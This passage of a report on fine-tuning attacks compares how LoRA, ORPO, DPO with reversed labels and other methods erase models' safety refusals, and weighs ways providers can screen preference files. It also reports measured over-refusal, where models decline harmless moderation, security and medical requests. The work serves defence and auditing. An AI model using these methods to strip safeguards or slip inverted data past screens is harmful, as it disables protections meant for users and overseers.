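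It is also possible that the training on Llama2-Chat 7B succeeded as measured by the preference margin. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a small exploratory DPO run that used correctly labelled pairs to teach refusal. The margin reached its target and training accuracy was close to 100%, yet the model's replies did not change, even on prompts from the training file. Yi and colleagues do not report final margins, so we can't tell whether the same thing happened to Llama.

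### Six training methods on four newer models

A later study, *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more methods and a newer generation of models. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, GLM-4-9B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it on the same few hundred harmful prompts with six methods. Four of these (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) are forms of supervised fine-tuning that train a small adapter. The other two, DPO and ORPO, learn from preference pairs, which the researchers inverted. They later added a seventh method, supervised training of all the model's weights.

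The test consisted of 1,900 harmful questions in ten categories, excluding any that closely matched the training data. Three automated judges assessed each reply, and the majority decided whether it was unsafe. (An appendix gives the threshold as "more than two" of the three, which would mean all of them, but this is probably a slip.) The verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 84% of a sample of 200 replies. The table gives the share of replies judged unsafe, which is close to a harmful-compliance rate.

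| Model | Before training | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO | Supervised, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 73.6% | 68.2% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 41.5% | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.1% | 78.1% | 75.5% | 72.6% | 56.0% | 59.6% | 77.4% | 79.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 24.8% | 75.4% | 63.9% | 49.3% | 33.8% | 42.7% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 8.9% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 22.6% | 79.6% | 51.3% |
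| Average | 28.8% | 59.0% | 54.7% | 50.1% | 36.0% | 41.6% | 75.4% | 71.1% |

ORPO has the highest average only because of its result on Gemma 2. On the other three models, supervised training of all the weights averages 77.7%, LoRA 75.7% and ORPO 74.1%, so the choice of method makes little difference for those models.

#### How much did DPO do?

The paper describes DPO in two conflicting ways. The main discussion places it in a "second tier" with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and an appendix says that group's scores range from 0.48 to 0.59. But the analysis of dataset size describes DPO and IA3 as largely ineffective, no matter how many examples the file contained.

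DPO raised the average share of unsafe replies by 12.8 points, to 41.6%. That is well below the range for the second tier, but the increase was too large on some models to call DPO ineffective. It added between 6 and 7 points on Llama 3.1 and on Mistral, which is a weak effect, but 18 points on GLM-4 and 20 on Gemma 2. Gemma gave unsafe replies to about 41 of the 1,900 questions before DPO and to about 429 afterwards.

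Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second, smaller training set. ORPO again had the largest effect, averaging 61%, and was again the only one of the six methods that substantially weakened Gemma 2. DPO had only a slight effect.

The runs comparing DPO, ORPO and supervised training mostly used the default settings of their training software, whereas Yi and colleagues searched for settings that worked on each model. The supervised adapter runs also used a different learning rate from the preference runs. These settings may partly explain why DPO performed worse than supervised training. The comparison between DPO and ORPO is fairer because both used the same learning rate and kind of adapter.

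### Why ORPO did more than DPO

ORPO stands for odds ratio preference optimization. In the notation used above for DPO, its loss for one pair is

L = −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ( log( odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ) )

where odds(y) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x)), and λ sets the weight of the second term. (The formula printed by Zhang and colleagues omits the logarithm inside σ.) The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response. The second rewards the model for making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. ORPO has no reference model and therefore no beta, so a provider's minimum beta would not restrain it.

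DPO can lower its loss just by making the refusal less likely, whereas ORPO's first term also pushes the model to make each token of the harmful answer more likely throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this difference inside Gemma 2 with the logit lens, a technique that shows the word each layer of the network would produce if the calculation stopped there. For one harmful question, the lens showed words of apology in the original model's later layers. After DPO it showed hesitant words such as "not" and "sure", and after ORPO it showed words from a harmful answer. This agrees well with the two formulas, but it is only one example.

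On Gemma 2, ORPO, which combines a supervised term with a preference term, reached 79.6%, compared with 22.6% for DPO and 8.9% for LoRA. The two terms seem to reinforce each other, but Zhang and colleagues did not run ORPO with either term removed, so the experiment does not establish how much each contributed. They argue that the form of the loss matters more than the number of weights trained, since ORPO with a small adapter had a larger effect on Gemma than supervised training of the whole model.

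"Preference fine-tuning" covers methods with very different risks, so a safety assessment of DPO does not carry over to another method just because both accept the same data file. The choice of method matters most on services such as Tinker, where customers supply the loss themselves.

### Is preference training a greater threat than supervised training?

Together, the two studies compare reversed DPO with supervised training on harmful answers in eight models. Supervised training did more damage in six of the eight, using LoRA as the supervised method for the newer four. The exceptions were Baichuan2-Chat 7B and Gemma 2, and even on Gemma 2, supervised training did more damage than DPO when it could change all the weights. Plain DPO therefore seems to be the weaker threat on most models, but this can't be assumed for any particular model.

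Gong, Ran and colleagues, in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025), found that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods they compared. They tested three main models on 50 harmful questions, training each model three times per method and averaging the results. At its most effective, supervised fine-tuning raised the harmful-compliance rate from 2% to about 91% for Llama-2-7B-chat, from 40% to 87% for Beaver-7B, and from 64% to 95% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. It also raised the rate from 6% to 86% for Llama-3-8B and from 30% to 80% for Qwen-2-7B.

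This ranking includes no preference method. It compares supervised fine-tuning with changing the system prompt, editing selected associations stored in the weights, and retraining a model's internal representation of harmful requests to resemble that of harmless ones. The study is strong evidence that supervised fine-tuning is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether reversed DPO or ORPO is less dangerous.

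Gong and colleagues found that very aggressive settings damaged the Llama model so badly that its compliance rate fell to nearly zero, much as reversed DPO left the 13B Llama model too damaged to answer. They also found that training on a single harmful topic made models more compliant on other topics, so the categories in a customer's file are a poor guide to which refusals the training will weaken.

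Reinforcement learning may be more harmful than either supervised or preference training. It uses a reward function to score new responses that the model writes during training. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence, found that harmful reinforcement learning broke the refusals of two Qwen2.5 models and Ministral-8B more thoroughly than harmful supervised training, and did less damage to their other abilities. *Bait* (2026) reports that several concurrent studies also found reinforcement learning more harmful than supervised training. These results don't directly apply to DPO, which learns from a fixed file and never scores new responses. But a provider that sells all three kinds of training should not assume that its preference service needs checks the most.

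The comparison offers limited reassurance about a provider that offers only DPO. Reversed DPO raised compliance on AdvBench in three of the four models Yi and colleagues tested, and raised the share of unsafe responses in all four models Zhang and colleagues tested. The increases ranged from a few points to more than 75, and no one has found a way to predict their size from the outside.

### What carries over to hosted services

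Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which AWS customers can train with DPO. Their figures, 35.1% before reversed DPO and 41.5% afterwards, are therefore a reasonable first estimate of what a small inverted file would do there at ordinary settings if nobody checked it. They are less informative about large files because the study used at most 390 pairs.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about large commercial models. None of the models tested had more than 13 billion parameters, and the results show no consistent trend with size to extrapolate. Reversed DPO changed the larger Baichuan model less than the smaller one. It changed the larger Llama model more than the smaller one, but mostly by making it break down. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, gives another reason not to generalise. It found signs that the training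 that turns a base model into an assistant changes its resistance to tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3.

Restricting the settings customers can change should help somewhat. Yi and colleagues could vary beta and the learning rate freely and pick the most successful run, while a customer of a hosted service has a narrower choice. But the 20-point rise on Gemma 2 came without any such search, so a provider can't assume that ordinary settings are safe.

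Neither study of reversed DPO included a data check before training or a release test after it, so the results describe an unguarded service, and these checks could make the outcome much better. How easily a release test would catch the damage depends on the model. The change in Gemma 2 is large enough for almost any refusal test to detect, but on a test of 50 questions, the change in Llama 3.1 would mean about 21 unsafe replies instead of 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Tests of general ability would not have revealed the damage either, since the four models' average score on the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used rose slightly after DPO, from 74.7 to 75.7.

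The experiments also did not test supervised training on the preferred responses followed by DPO, a sequence that providers recommend. With inverted pairs, the first stage would be supervised training on harmful answers, which did far more damage than DPO to most of these models. The DPO figures alone therefore probably understate the risk from a customer who runs both stages.

The models in the two studies date from 2023 and 2024. Neither study tested GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, Gemini or Nova, and Zhang and colleagues say they left out proprietary models for legal reasons. The studies also didn't cover the recent Qwen, GLM and Kimi models that newer training services offer, or models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A separate paper, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), reports that preference fine-tuning weakened refusals in proprietary as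 well as open-weight models.

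## Legitimate reasons to train a model to refuse less

Banning every pair that marks a refusal as the worse response would stop reversed DPO, but it would also exclude customers who encounter over-refusal in their ordinary work. Amazon itself uses reversed DPO to address this problem, and it offers the resulting versions of its Nova models to approved customers.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

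An early test, *XSTest* (2023), contains 250 hand-written prompts that are safe but look unsafe, along with unsafe prompts of similar form for contrast. One safe prompt is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *XSTest* attributes wrong refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to particular words and phrases regardless of what the request means. The test soon became too easy for newer models, and by 2024 Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of the safe prompts.

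*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and then rewrote each one into five requests meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless. This left about 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several of the strongest models refused. Another 600 toxic prompts serve as a control, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

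The voting models passed as safe 16% of the prompts that experts labeled toxic. Few of the candidate prompts were toxic, so Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of the finished set is harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because several good models would refuse a prompt that really is harmful. An auditor shouldn't expect a well-behaved model to answer every prompt in that subset.

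Among the 32 models in that study, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models, so a customer who asks for fewer needless refusals is not necessarily asking for a less safe model. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. The corresponding figures for Airavata, a model built for India, were 40.7% and 11.7%.

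The two studies tested different models. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model refused toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model in their study could pass either by refusing a toxic prompt or by answering it harmlessly. Their later result is more useful to a provider because it shows that a model can refuse little and still be safe, though it doesn't show that further training will make a given model do both.

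### Why safety training causes it

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts, but most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn to associate the harmless parts with refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless content remained. A prompt about burgling an office, for instance, became one about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet.

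They then took a version of Llama 3 with its refusals already removed and trained it to refuse again. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them. When harmless prompts with helpful answers carried four-fifths of the weight in training, it still refused 71%.

The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. When trained with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the model refused 57% of a set of everyday user questions and 96% of a set of school maths problems. With 248 examples built from the rewritten prompts, it refused 21% and 1%. The model was somewhat less safe with the smaller set, complying with 8.0% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, compared with 1.4% with the larger set and 86% before any refusal training. These figures are approximate because they come from matching keywords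 in the replies.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses safe prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained base models on the same harmful prompts but varied the refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from refusals that opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, it answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When it learned from the same refusals without the apology, it answered 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second set. Moving the apology to the end of the response also helped, which suggests that a model learns to produce a stock opening before it has processed much of the request.

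A third explanation concerns the gradients. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, consider a harmless prompt that looks risky. Let g₁ be the gradient of the supervised loss when the target is a refusal, g₂ the gradient when the target is a helpful answer, and G the combined gradient from harmful prompts paired with refusals. A small training step of size η on the harmful prompts changes log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer) for the harmless prompt by about

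η ⟨ g₁ − g₂ , G ⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, G was more similar to g₁ than to g₂. Training on harmful prompts therefore tends to make the model more likely to refuse such harmless prompts, even when every label is correct.

When a customer trains on an over-refusal pair, a DPO step moves the weights in the direction g₁ − g₂. To a first approximation, this raises the loss on refusing harmful prompts in proportion to the same inner product. Correcting responses to the harmless prompts that safety training pushed hardest towards refusal should therefore also weaken refusals of harmful prompts the most. This calculation covers only a single small step, but it fits the Arabic safety experiment described earlier, where training on a mix of safety pairs and over-refusal pairs left three of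 four models refusing fewer harmful prompts.

### Which customers need this, and what they would submit

A content moderation team needs a model that will read abusive posts and say which rule they break. A typical prompt quotes the post and asks for a verdict, so the request is harmless even if the post is vile. If the model declines, the team can pair the correct verdict with the refusal to make an over-refusal pair. Most of the team's other pairs would contrast a right verdict with a wrong one and contain no refusal. Such teams do train models on their own data. Shin reports in *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova* that tuning raised F1, a score that combines missed and false detections, by an average of 7.3% over the untuned Nova Lite.

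Over-refusal is also a particular problem for such teams because terms for social groups can trigger it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had only written about being proud to be Jewish.

Security firms have a stronger case, but their data is harder to classify. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, yet the three models in the study refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack) and 34.3% for malware analysis. These figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and the models date from 2024, so current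 rates may be quite different.

Many of the pairs in a security firm's file would be over-refusal pairs, such as one in which an explanation of how a piece of malware survives a restart is preferred to a refusal. But a firm that tests its clients' staff may also need a convincing phishing email. A pair in which that email is preferred to a refusal is an over-refusal pair if the firm is genuine and an inverted pair if it is not, even though the text would be the same.

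Stating the purpose in the prompt did not help. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Models may have learned to refuse such prompts because attackers make the same claims. A sentence in a prompt is poor evidence of who is asking, and a provider that has separately checked a customer's identity and business knows much more.

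Whether a medical service needs a model that refuses less depends on the task. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four proprietary models in nine languages and found that explicit refusals were rare. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. A service that only answers questions like these has little reason to submit preference pairs about refusal.

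*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions to a robot that assists patients, and that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A company building such a robot might submit over-refusal pairs for harmless instructions and safety pairs for dangerous ones, to teach the model to tell them apart.

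Some refusals come from outside the model, and training on preference pairs can't remove them. Anthropic runs separate classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 to detect risky cybersecurity requests, and it accepts that they will block some harmless ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions with the earlier Fable 5. Before asking for a retrained model, a customer should find out whether the refusals come from the model or from something outside it.

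### Amazon's customizable settings

Amazon offers approved customers a Nova model with some of its safeguards relaxed. It announced the option for Nova Lite and Nova Pro in October 2025, in AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). The settings cover four areas, which Amazon calls pillars:

- **Safety:** dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
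- **Sensitive content:** profanity, nudity and bullying.
- **Fairness:** bias and cultural considerations.
- **Security:** malware and malicious content.

AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* permits only three combinations: security alone; safety, sensitive content and fairness together; or all four. Some controls always stay on, including those that prevent harm to children and protect privacy. Customers with an approved business use contact their AWS account manager to get access. The guide gives no criteria for approval.

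Nova has two layers of moderation. The core model has learned to refuse, and a separate output model checks its responses before the user sees them. The settings adjust both layers. If Amazon retrained only the core model, the output model could still block its answers.

Hu's *Teaching models to forget*, a post on Amazon's blog, describes the technique behind the settings as a reversed form of DPO. Amazon's researchers gather prompts in the areas they want to relax, generate a refusal and an answer to each, and train the model away from the refusals and towards the answers. This training produces an adapter, which Amazon shares with the approved customer to deploy as a custom model. The customer never supplies or sees the preference pairs.

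The researchers also tried a method that only pushes the model away from refusals, with no preferred answer. It barely changed the model's behaviour, which they attributed to Nova's strong safety training. Under reversed DPO, the preferred answers kept gaining probability relative to the reference model. The DPO loss can fall without this gain, so the gain is evidence that reversed DPO can teach a model to answer as well as to stop refusing.

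AWS measured the effect on Nova 2 Lite. The table gives the share of prompts that the model refused.

| Test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts (written to probe the safeguards) | 98.1% | 47.0% |
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |

The model lost little general ability. Its scores fell from 94.1% to 92.6% on following instructions, from 86.4% to 85.2% on mathematics, and from 74.8% to 73.0% on writing code.

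These figures help fill a gap in the evidence, since the two main studies of reversed DPO tested only open-weight models. On a commercial model, the technique more than halved refusals in all four pillars, without the collapse in quality it caused in some older models. But Amazon's researchers chose the data and settings, so a customer with a file of inverted pairs might well achieve less.

AWS reports a lower refusal rate as a gain for legitimate users, but it doesn't say how many of the newly answered prompts should have been answered. Refusals fell in all four pillars, so the test can't show whether relaxing security alone would leave the other three unchanged. The post also gives no before-and-after results for the controls on child safety and privacy. AWS says the model behaves identically to the original outside the chosen areas. That is a strong claim for a method that changes how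 a model responds in general, and an auditor should ask for the measurements. The published results also come from a newer model than those covered by the settings guide, which lists only Nova Lite and Pro. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* identifies both as version 1.0.

### Who should supply the pairs?

In one arrangement, such as Amazon's settings, the provider trains the relaxed model and decides who may use it. In the other, customers supply the preference pairs and the provider trains on them.

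The first arrangement is easier to make safe. The provider knows what the training data contains and can test one adapter thoroughly before giving it to many customers. It can also judge the phishing request by who is asking, which a filter on the training file cannot do. Anthropic does something similar without retraining. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the two as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.

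But approval is a check on the customer, and it is weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. An approved company can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and if it builds the model into a product, people Amazon has never vetted will use it. The settings are also coarse, so a security firm that needs phishing emails for staff training has to accept relaxed safeguards on malware as well.

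Customers who supply their own pairs can be far more precise, because they know which prompts the model wrongly refuses. The 248 closely matched examples in Xue and colleagues' experiment show how much that precision can help. But the provider must judge every file, and it may be unable to tell some honest pairs from hostile ones. Even honest pairs can weaken other refusals.

Another objection is that requiring approval favours large customers. A big company is more likely to have a responsive account manager, and a two-person security firm may find it harder to prove that its business is genuine. Without published criteria, the small firm can't easily tell whether applying is worth the effort. Price is another concern. Amazon's Nova Forge, which lets customers build custom versions of Nova and includes tools for setting up their own safety guardrails, costs $100,000 a year, according to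 SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025).

The objection has some merit, but there is little evidence for it. AWS also accepts requests for the moderation settings through an ordinary support case, and the only charge it mentions for running the resulting model is the standard one for custom models. AWS has published nothing that shows whether small firms fare worse. A provider could address much of the concern by publishing its criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and allowing appeals.

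The provider could also require approval only when a request's acceptability depends on who is asking. A question about killing a computer process is harmless whoever asks it, so a customer shouldn't need approval to train on it. A request for a working phishing email is acceptable from some people but not others, so it makes sense for the provider to check the customer first.

Amazon runs both arrangements, since it also lets customers run DPO on Nova with their own pairs. Its approval process can therefore restrict access to relaxed safeguards only as well as its checks on those customers' training do. For Nova Forge models deployed through its SageMaker service, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that check for harmful inputs and outputs, with no human review. If they find a likely violation, AWS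 may ask the customer to explain and can suspend access. These checks begin once the model is in use, after any inverted pairs in the training file have already affected it.

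## Screening preference pairs before training

A provider receives the customer's file before training, so screening the data is its earliest chance to catch inverted pairs. But a safety pair and its inverted version contain the same text, so a filter that ignores the preference labels must pass both or block both.

Suppose a filter for harmful text flags 95% of safety pairs. It will also flag 95% of inverted pairs. If one in 50 of the pairs with harmful text is inverted, so is one in 50 of the flagged pairs. The provider has learned that the file contains harmful text, but not which way the customer wants to push the model. A better harm classifier doesn't help, since even a perfect one would flag both kinds of pair.

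A useful screen therefore has to take the labels into account. The table compares five designs under the generous assumption that every classifier is accurate.

| Screen | Safety pair | Inverted pair | Over-refusal pair | Honest customers it would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score all the text in the file | Flagged | Flagged | Passes | Customers teaching a model to refuse; content moderation teams |
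| Score only the preferred responses | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Security firms; customers whose preferred answer is merely the less harmful of two |
| Compare the two responses for harm and refusal | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Security firms |
| Have a language model read each labelled pair | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Security firms, unless the model also has reliable information about the customer |
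| Count how often the file rejects a refusal | Passes | Counted | Counted | Customers who want fewer needless refusals |

### Scoring text for harm

Scoring the whole file is the easiest design to build, because a provider can reuse the moderation tool it already runs on chat messages. Besides blocking safety pairs, this design raises many false alarms on data unrelated to safety. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset about the quality of answers. One flagged example reflected on people's fear of death. A provider that rejected every job with a flagged row would reject almost any large file of this kind, so providers have to set a limit for the file as a whole.

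The simplest improvement is to score only the preferred responses. Safety pairs then pass because their preferred response is a refusal, and inverted pairs fail. The classifier still needs the prompt as context, since an answer like "yes, twice that amount" is meaningless without it. But it must judge only the response, or it will flag every safety pair for its harmful prompt.

A screen that checks only preferred responses can flag much of the data used to make models safer. To find clean safety pairs for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify every response in two popular public datasets, with about 43,000 and 49,000 pairs, as safe or unsafe. In one, which developers commonly use for safety training, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the preferred response was only the safer of the two and was often still harmful.

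Those flags would not necessarily be mistakes. DPO on two harmful answers teaches the model to favour the milder one rather than to refuse, so a provider could reasonably decline the file. But the customer is not hostile and deserves an explanation instead of a suspension.

In the other dataset, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because the labels recorded which answer was more helpful. Kumar and colleagues note that the rejected response was frequently the safer one. A customer could therefore submit some inverted pairs just by downloading a well-known dataset and uploading it unchanged.

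Kumar and colleagues solved their own problem by keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. A provider can't impose that rule on its customers because most preference files concern tone or accuracy, and both responses in a typical pair are harmless.

### Comparing the two responses

A screen can use more of the information in a pair by scoring both responses and subtracting. Let h(y) be a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that response y is harmful given the prompt, and let q(y) be its estimate that y is a refusal. Two differences then describe the pair:

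harm gap = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)

refusal gap = q(y⁺) − q(y⁻)

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of both, so this screen can distinguish a safety pair from its inverted version. The invented values below illustrate the pattern.

| Pair | Harm gap | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pair | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Inverted pair | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Over-refusal pair | 0 | −0.9 |
| Two harmful answers, the milder one preferred | −0.3 | 0 |
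| Two harmless answers that differ in tone | 0 | 0 |

The harm gap distinguishes inverted pairs from over-refusal pairs, which have the same refusal gap. Screening on the harm gap also passes pairs with two harmful answers, which a screen of only the preferred answer would flag. The provider may or may not want this. A large positive harm gap deserves a flag whatever the refusal gap is, because the customer is asking for the more harmful of two answers.

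A provider can also use the same two numbers to catch honest mistakes. It could take every pair that sets a refusal against a harmful answer and calculate how often the refusal is preferred. In a normal safety file, the figure should be close to 100%. If it is close to zero, the customer may well have reversed the labels when converting the file, and the provider can ask about that before doing anything else. A hostile customer who got the same question would learn only that the provider had noticed the reversal.

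Screening depends entirely on the harm score, and a phishing email gets the same score whether a security firm or a criminal requests it.

### Having a language model read the pairs

A language model can make distinctions that a small classifier tends to miss, such as whether someone asking about a poison wants to know how it works or how to use it. If a provider asked a model directly whether each pair looks inverted, the answer would be hard to check. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) splits the judgement into steps. Its method is designed to create preference labels, but a provider could use it to screen pairs by comparing its labels with the customer's.

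The model, Llama-3.3-70B, first reads the prompt without the responses and records its topic and five yes-or-no facts, including whether it is a request for a specific method or a series of steps. It then records four more facts about each response, including whether the response is mainly a refusal and whether it contains substantive information. Eight fixed rules turn these records into a verdict on each response. If the topic is sensitive and the prompt is a request for a method or steps, a refusal is justified and a substantive answer counts as harmful compliance. If the topic is harmless, a refusal is unjustified and a substantive answer counts as helpful. A question about a sensitive topic should also be answered if it has an educational, historical or fictional setting and isn't a request for a method or steps.

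Finally, a fixed ranking orders the verdicts from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance. An inverted pair contradicts this ranking because the customer has preferred harmful compliance to a justified refusal. The customer's choice in an over-refusal pair agrees with the ranking.

If a customer appeals, the provider could point to the stored fact that produced the flag ("this prompt asks for steps"), and the customer could dispute it. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether people find more errors when they have the stored facts.

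An automated solver confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same set of facts. Most of the uncertainty comes from how the model classifies prompts. On 200 prompts that six people had also classified, the model agreed with the most common human answer 94% of the time on whether a prompt asked for a specific method, but only 79% of the time on topic and 76% on whether it asked for steps. In all 43 errors about steps, the model recorded a request for steps where most people had not. In a screen, that error would make some innocent questions about sensitive topics look operational, and an over-refusal pair built on one of them would look inverted.

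The rules also cause false alarms because they don't distinguish harmful instructions from detailed safe alternatives. A response that steers a user towards something legal could count as harmful compliance, so a customer who wants the model to redirect people instead of flatly refusing might have a good safety file rejected.

The model failed to produce a usable record for eight of the 200 prompts, and all eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It replied to them with a refusal or a supportive message instead of classifying the text. A screen that treated a missing verdict as a pass would let through some of the worst rows in a file, so it should send rows without a verdict to a person or another model.

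The model should also read the prompt separately from the responses. In an earlier version, Lyu and Rahmani had it read the prompt together with each response, and it described the same prompt in two different ways for 291 of 481 pairs. Switching to separate readings reversed 65 of the 465 labels they kept.

Labels also depend on which model reads the prompts and how it is asked. When Lyu and Rahmani had two other language models read the prompts, about 10% of the labels reversed with one and 9% with the other. When they asked the original model for a direct verdict instead of step-by-step records, it reversed 93 of 443 labels, or 21%. The pairs came from a selected set, and most contrasted a helpful answer with an unjustified refusal, so these rates may not hold for blatant inverted pairs, which should be easier to read. Even so, a provider shouldn't fail a job because its screen disagrees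 with one label.

Providers can afford to have a language model read every preference pair. Egler and colleagues spent about $1 on each audit, in which a language model inspected a training file and questioned the models from before and after training, while the average training job cost $120. A very large file would cost more to audit, but a provider could limit the cost by running a cheap refusal detector over every row and using the language model only on pairs in which exactly one response is a refusal or one response is much more harmful than the other.

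Reading a sample instead would save money but would miss too many inverted pairs. If 1% of a file's pairs are inverted, a reader who checks 100 pairs at random has a 37% chance of seeing no inverted ones.

### Counting rejected refusals

The last design measures the share of pairs in which the customer preferred another response over a refusal. Refusals are easy to detect because they tend to use similar phrases, and no one has to judge which requests are dangerous.

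The count of over-refusal pairs is a poor reason to block a job, since blocking would stop customers who only want fewer needless refusals. It is more useful as a measure of risk. Over-refusal pairs can also weaken refusals of harmful prompts, so a job with a high share of them may affect refusals whatever the customer intends. The provider could still run the job but apply a stricter release test.

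### What providers say about their checks

Microsoft gives the fullest description of a data check. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service examines training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm as it imports the file. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and does not charge for the job. Microsoft doesn't disclose the severity threshold, and customers cannot change it.

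Microsoft's guide names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 but does not mention preference pairs. Microsoft also promotes DPO for meeting "safety requirements", which may call for safety pairs. A job that uses such pairs could fail the check if it scores both sides of each pair, but should pass if it scores only the preferred side. Nothing in the guide indicates which method the check uses.

The data check can block a training job even when Microsoft has approved the customer to modify the content filters on its deployed models. Ayala (2025) described such a case in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum. Her organization had this approval and was building a classifier, but the training job failed with a count of 70 for violence in the validation file. She could not remove the examples because the classifier needed them.

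OpenAI has published less. *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which OpenAI published in 2023 before it offered DPO, stated that training data went through its moderation tool and a second system based on GPT-4, which looked for data that conflicted with its safety standards. OpenAI's current DPO guide describes a release test but no check on the training file.

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that a file check continued. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained of an "unsafe training file" error on jobs for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, asked what had triggered it, and said OpenAI had never clearly explained such blocks. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, another customer reported that supervised training of GPT-4o on 1,000 responses had worked. The customer then used the same responses as the preferred side of a DPO file.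 That file passed the check before training, but OpenAI blocked the finished model. A single unconfirmed report can't establish why, but it is consistent with the file check and the release test measuring different things.

Google Cloud's preference-tuning guides cover format, length and file size but don't mention checking what the responses contain. The service can drop individual examples, and Google's *Interface PreferenceOptimizationDataStats* provides for a list of dropped rows with a reason for each, but it doesn't list the possible reasons. For supervised tuning, Google Cloud gives example reasons such as too many tokens or an invalid image, followed by "etc.", so harmful content might be another reason. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* covers classifiers for detecting suspicious activity and the logging of customers' prompts for investigation, but it concerns how customers use models.

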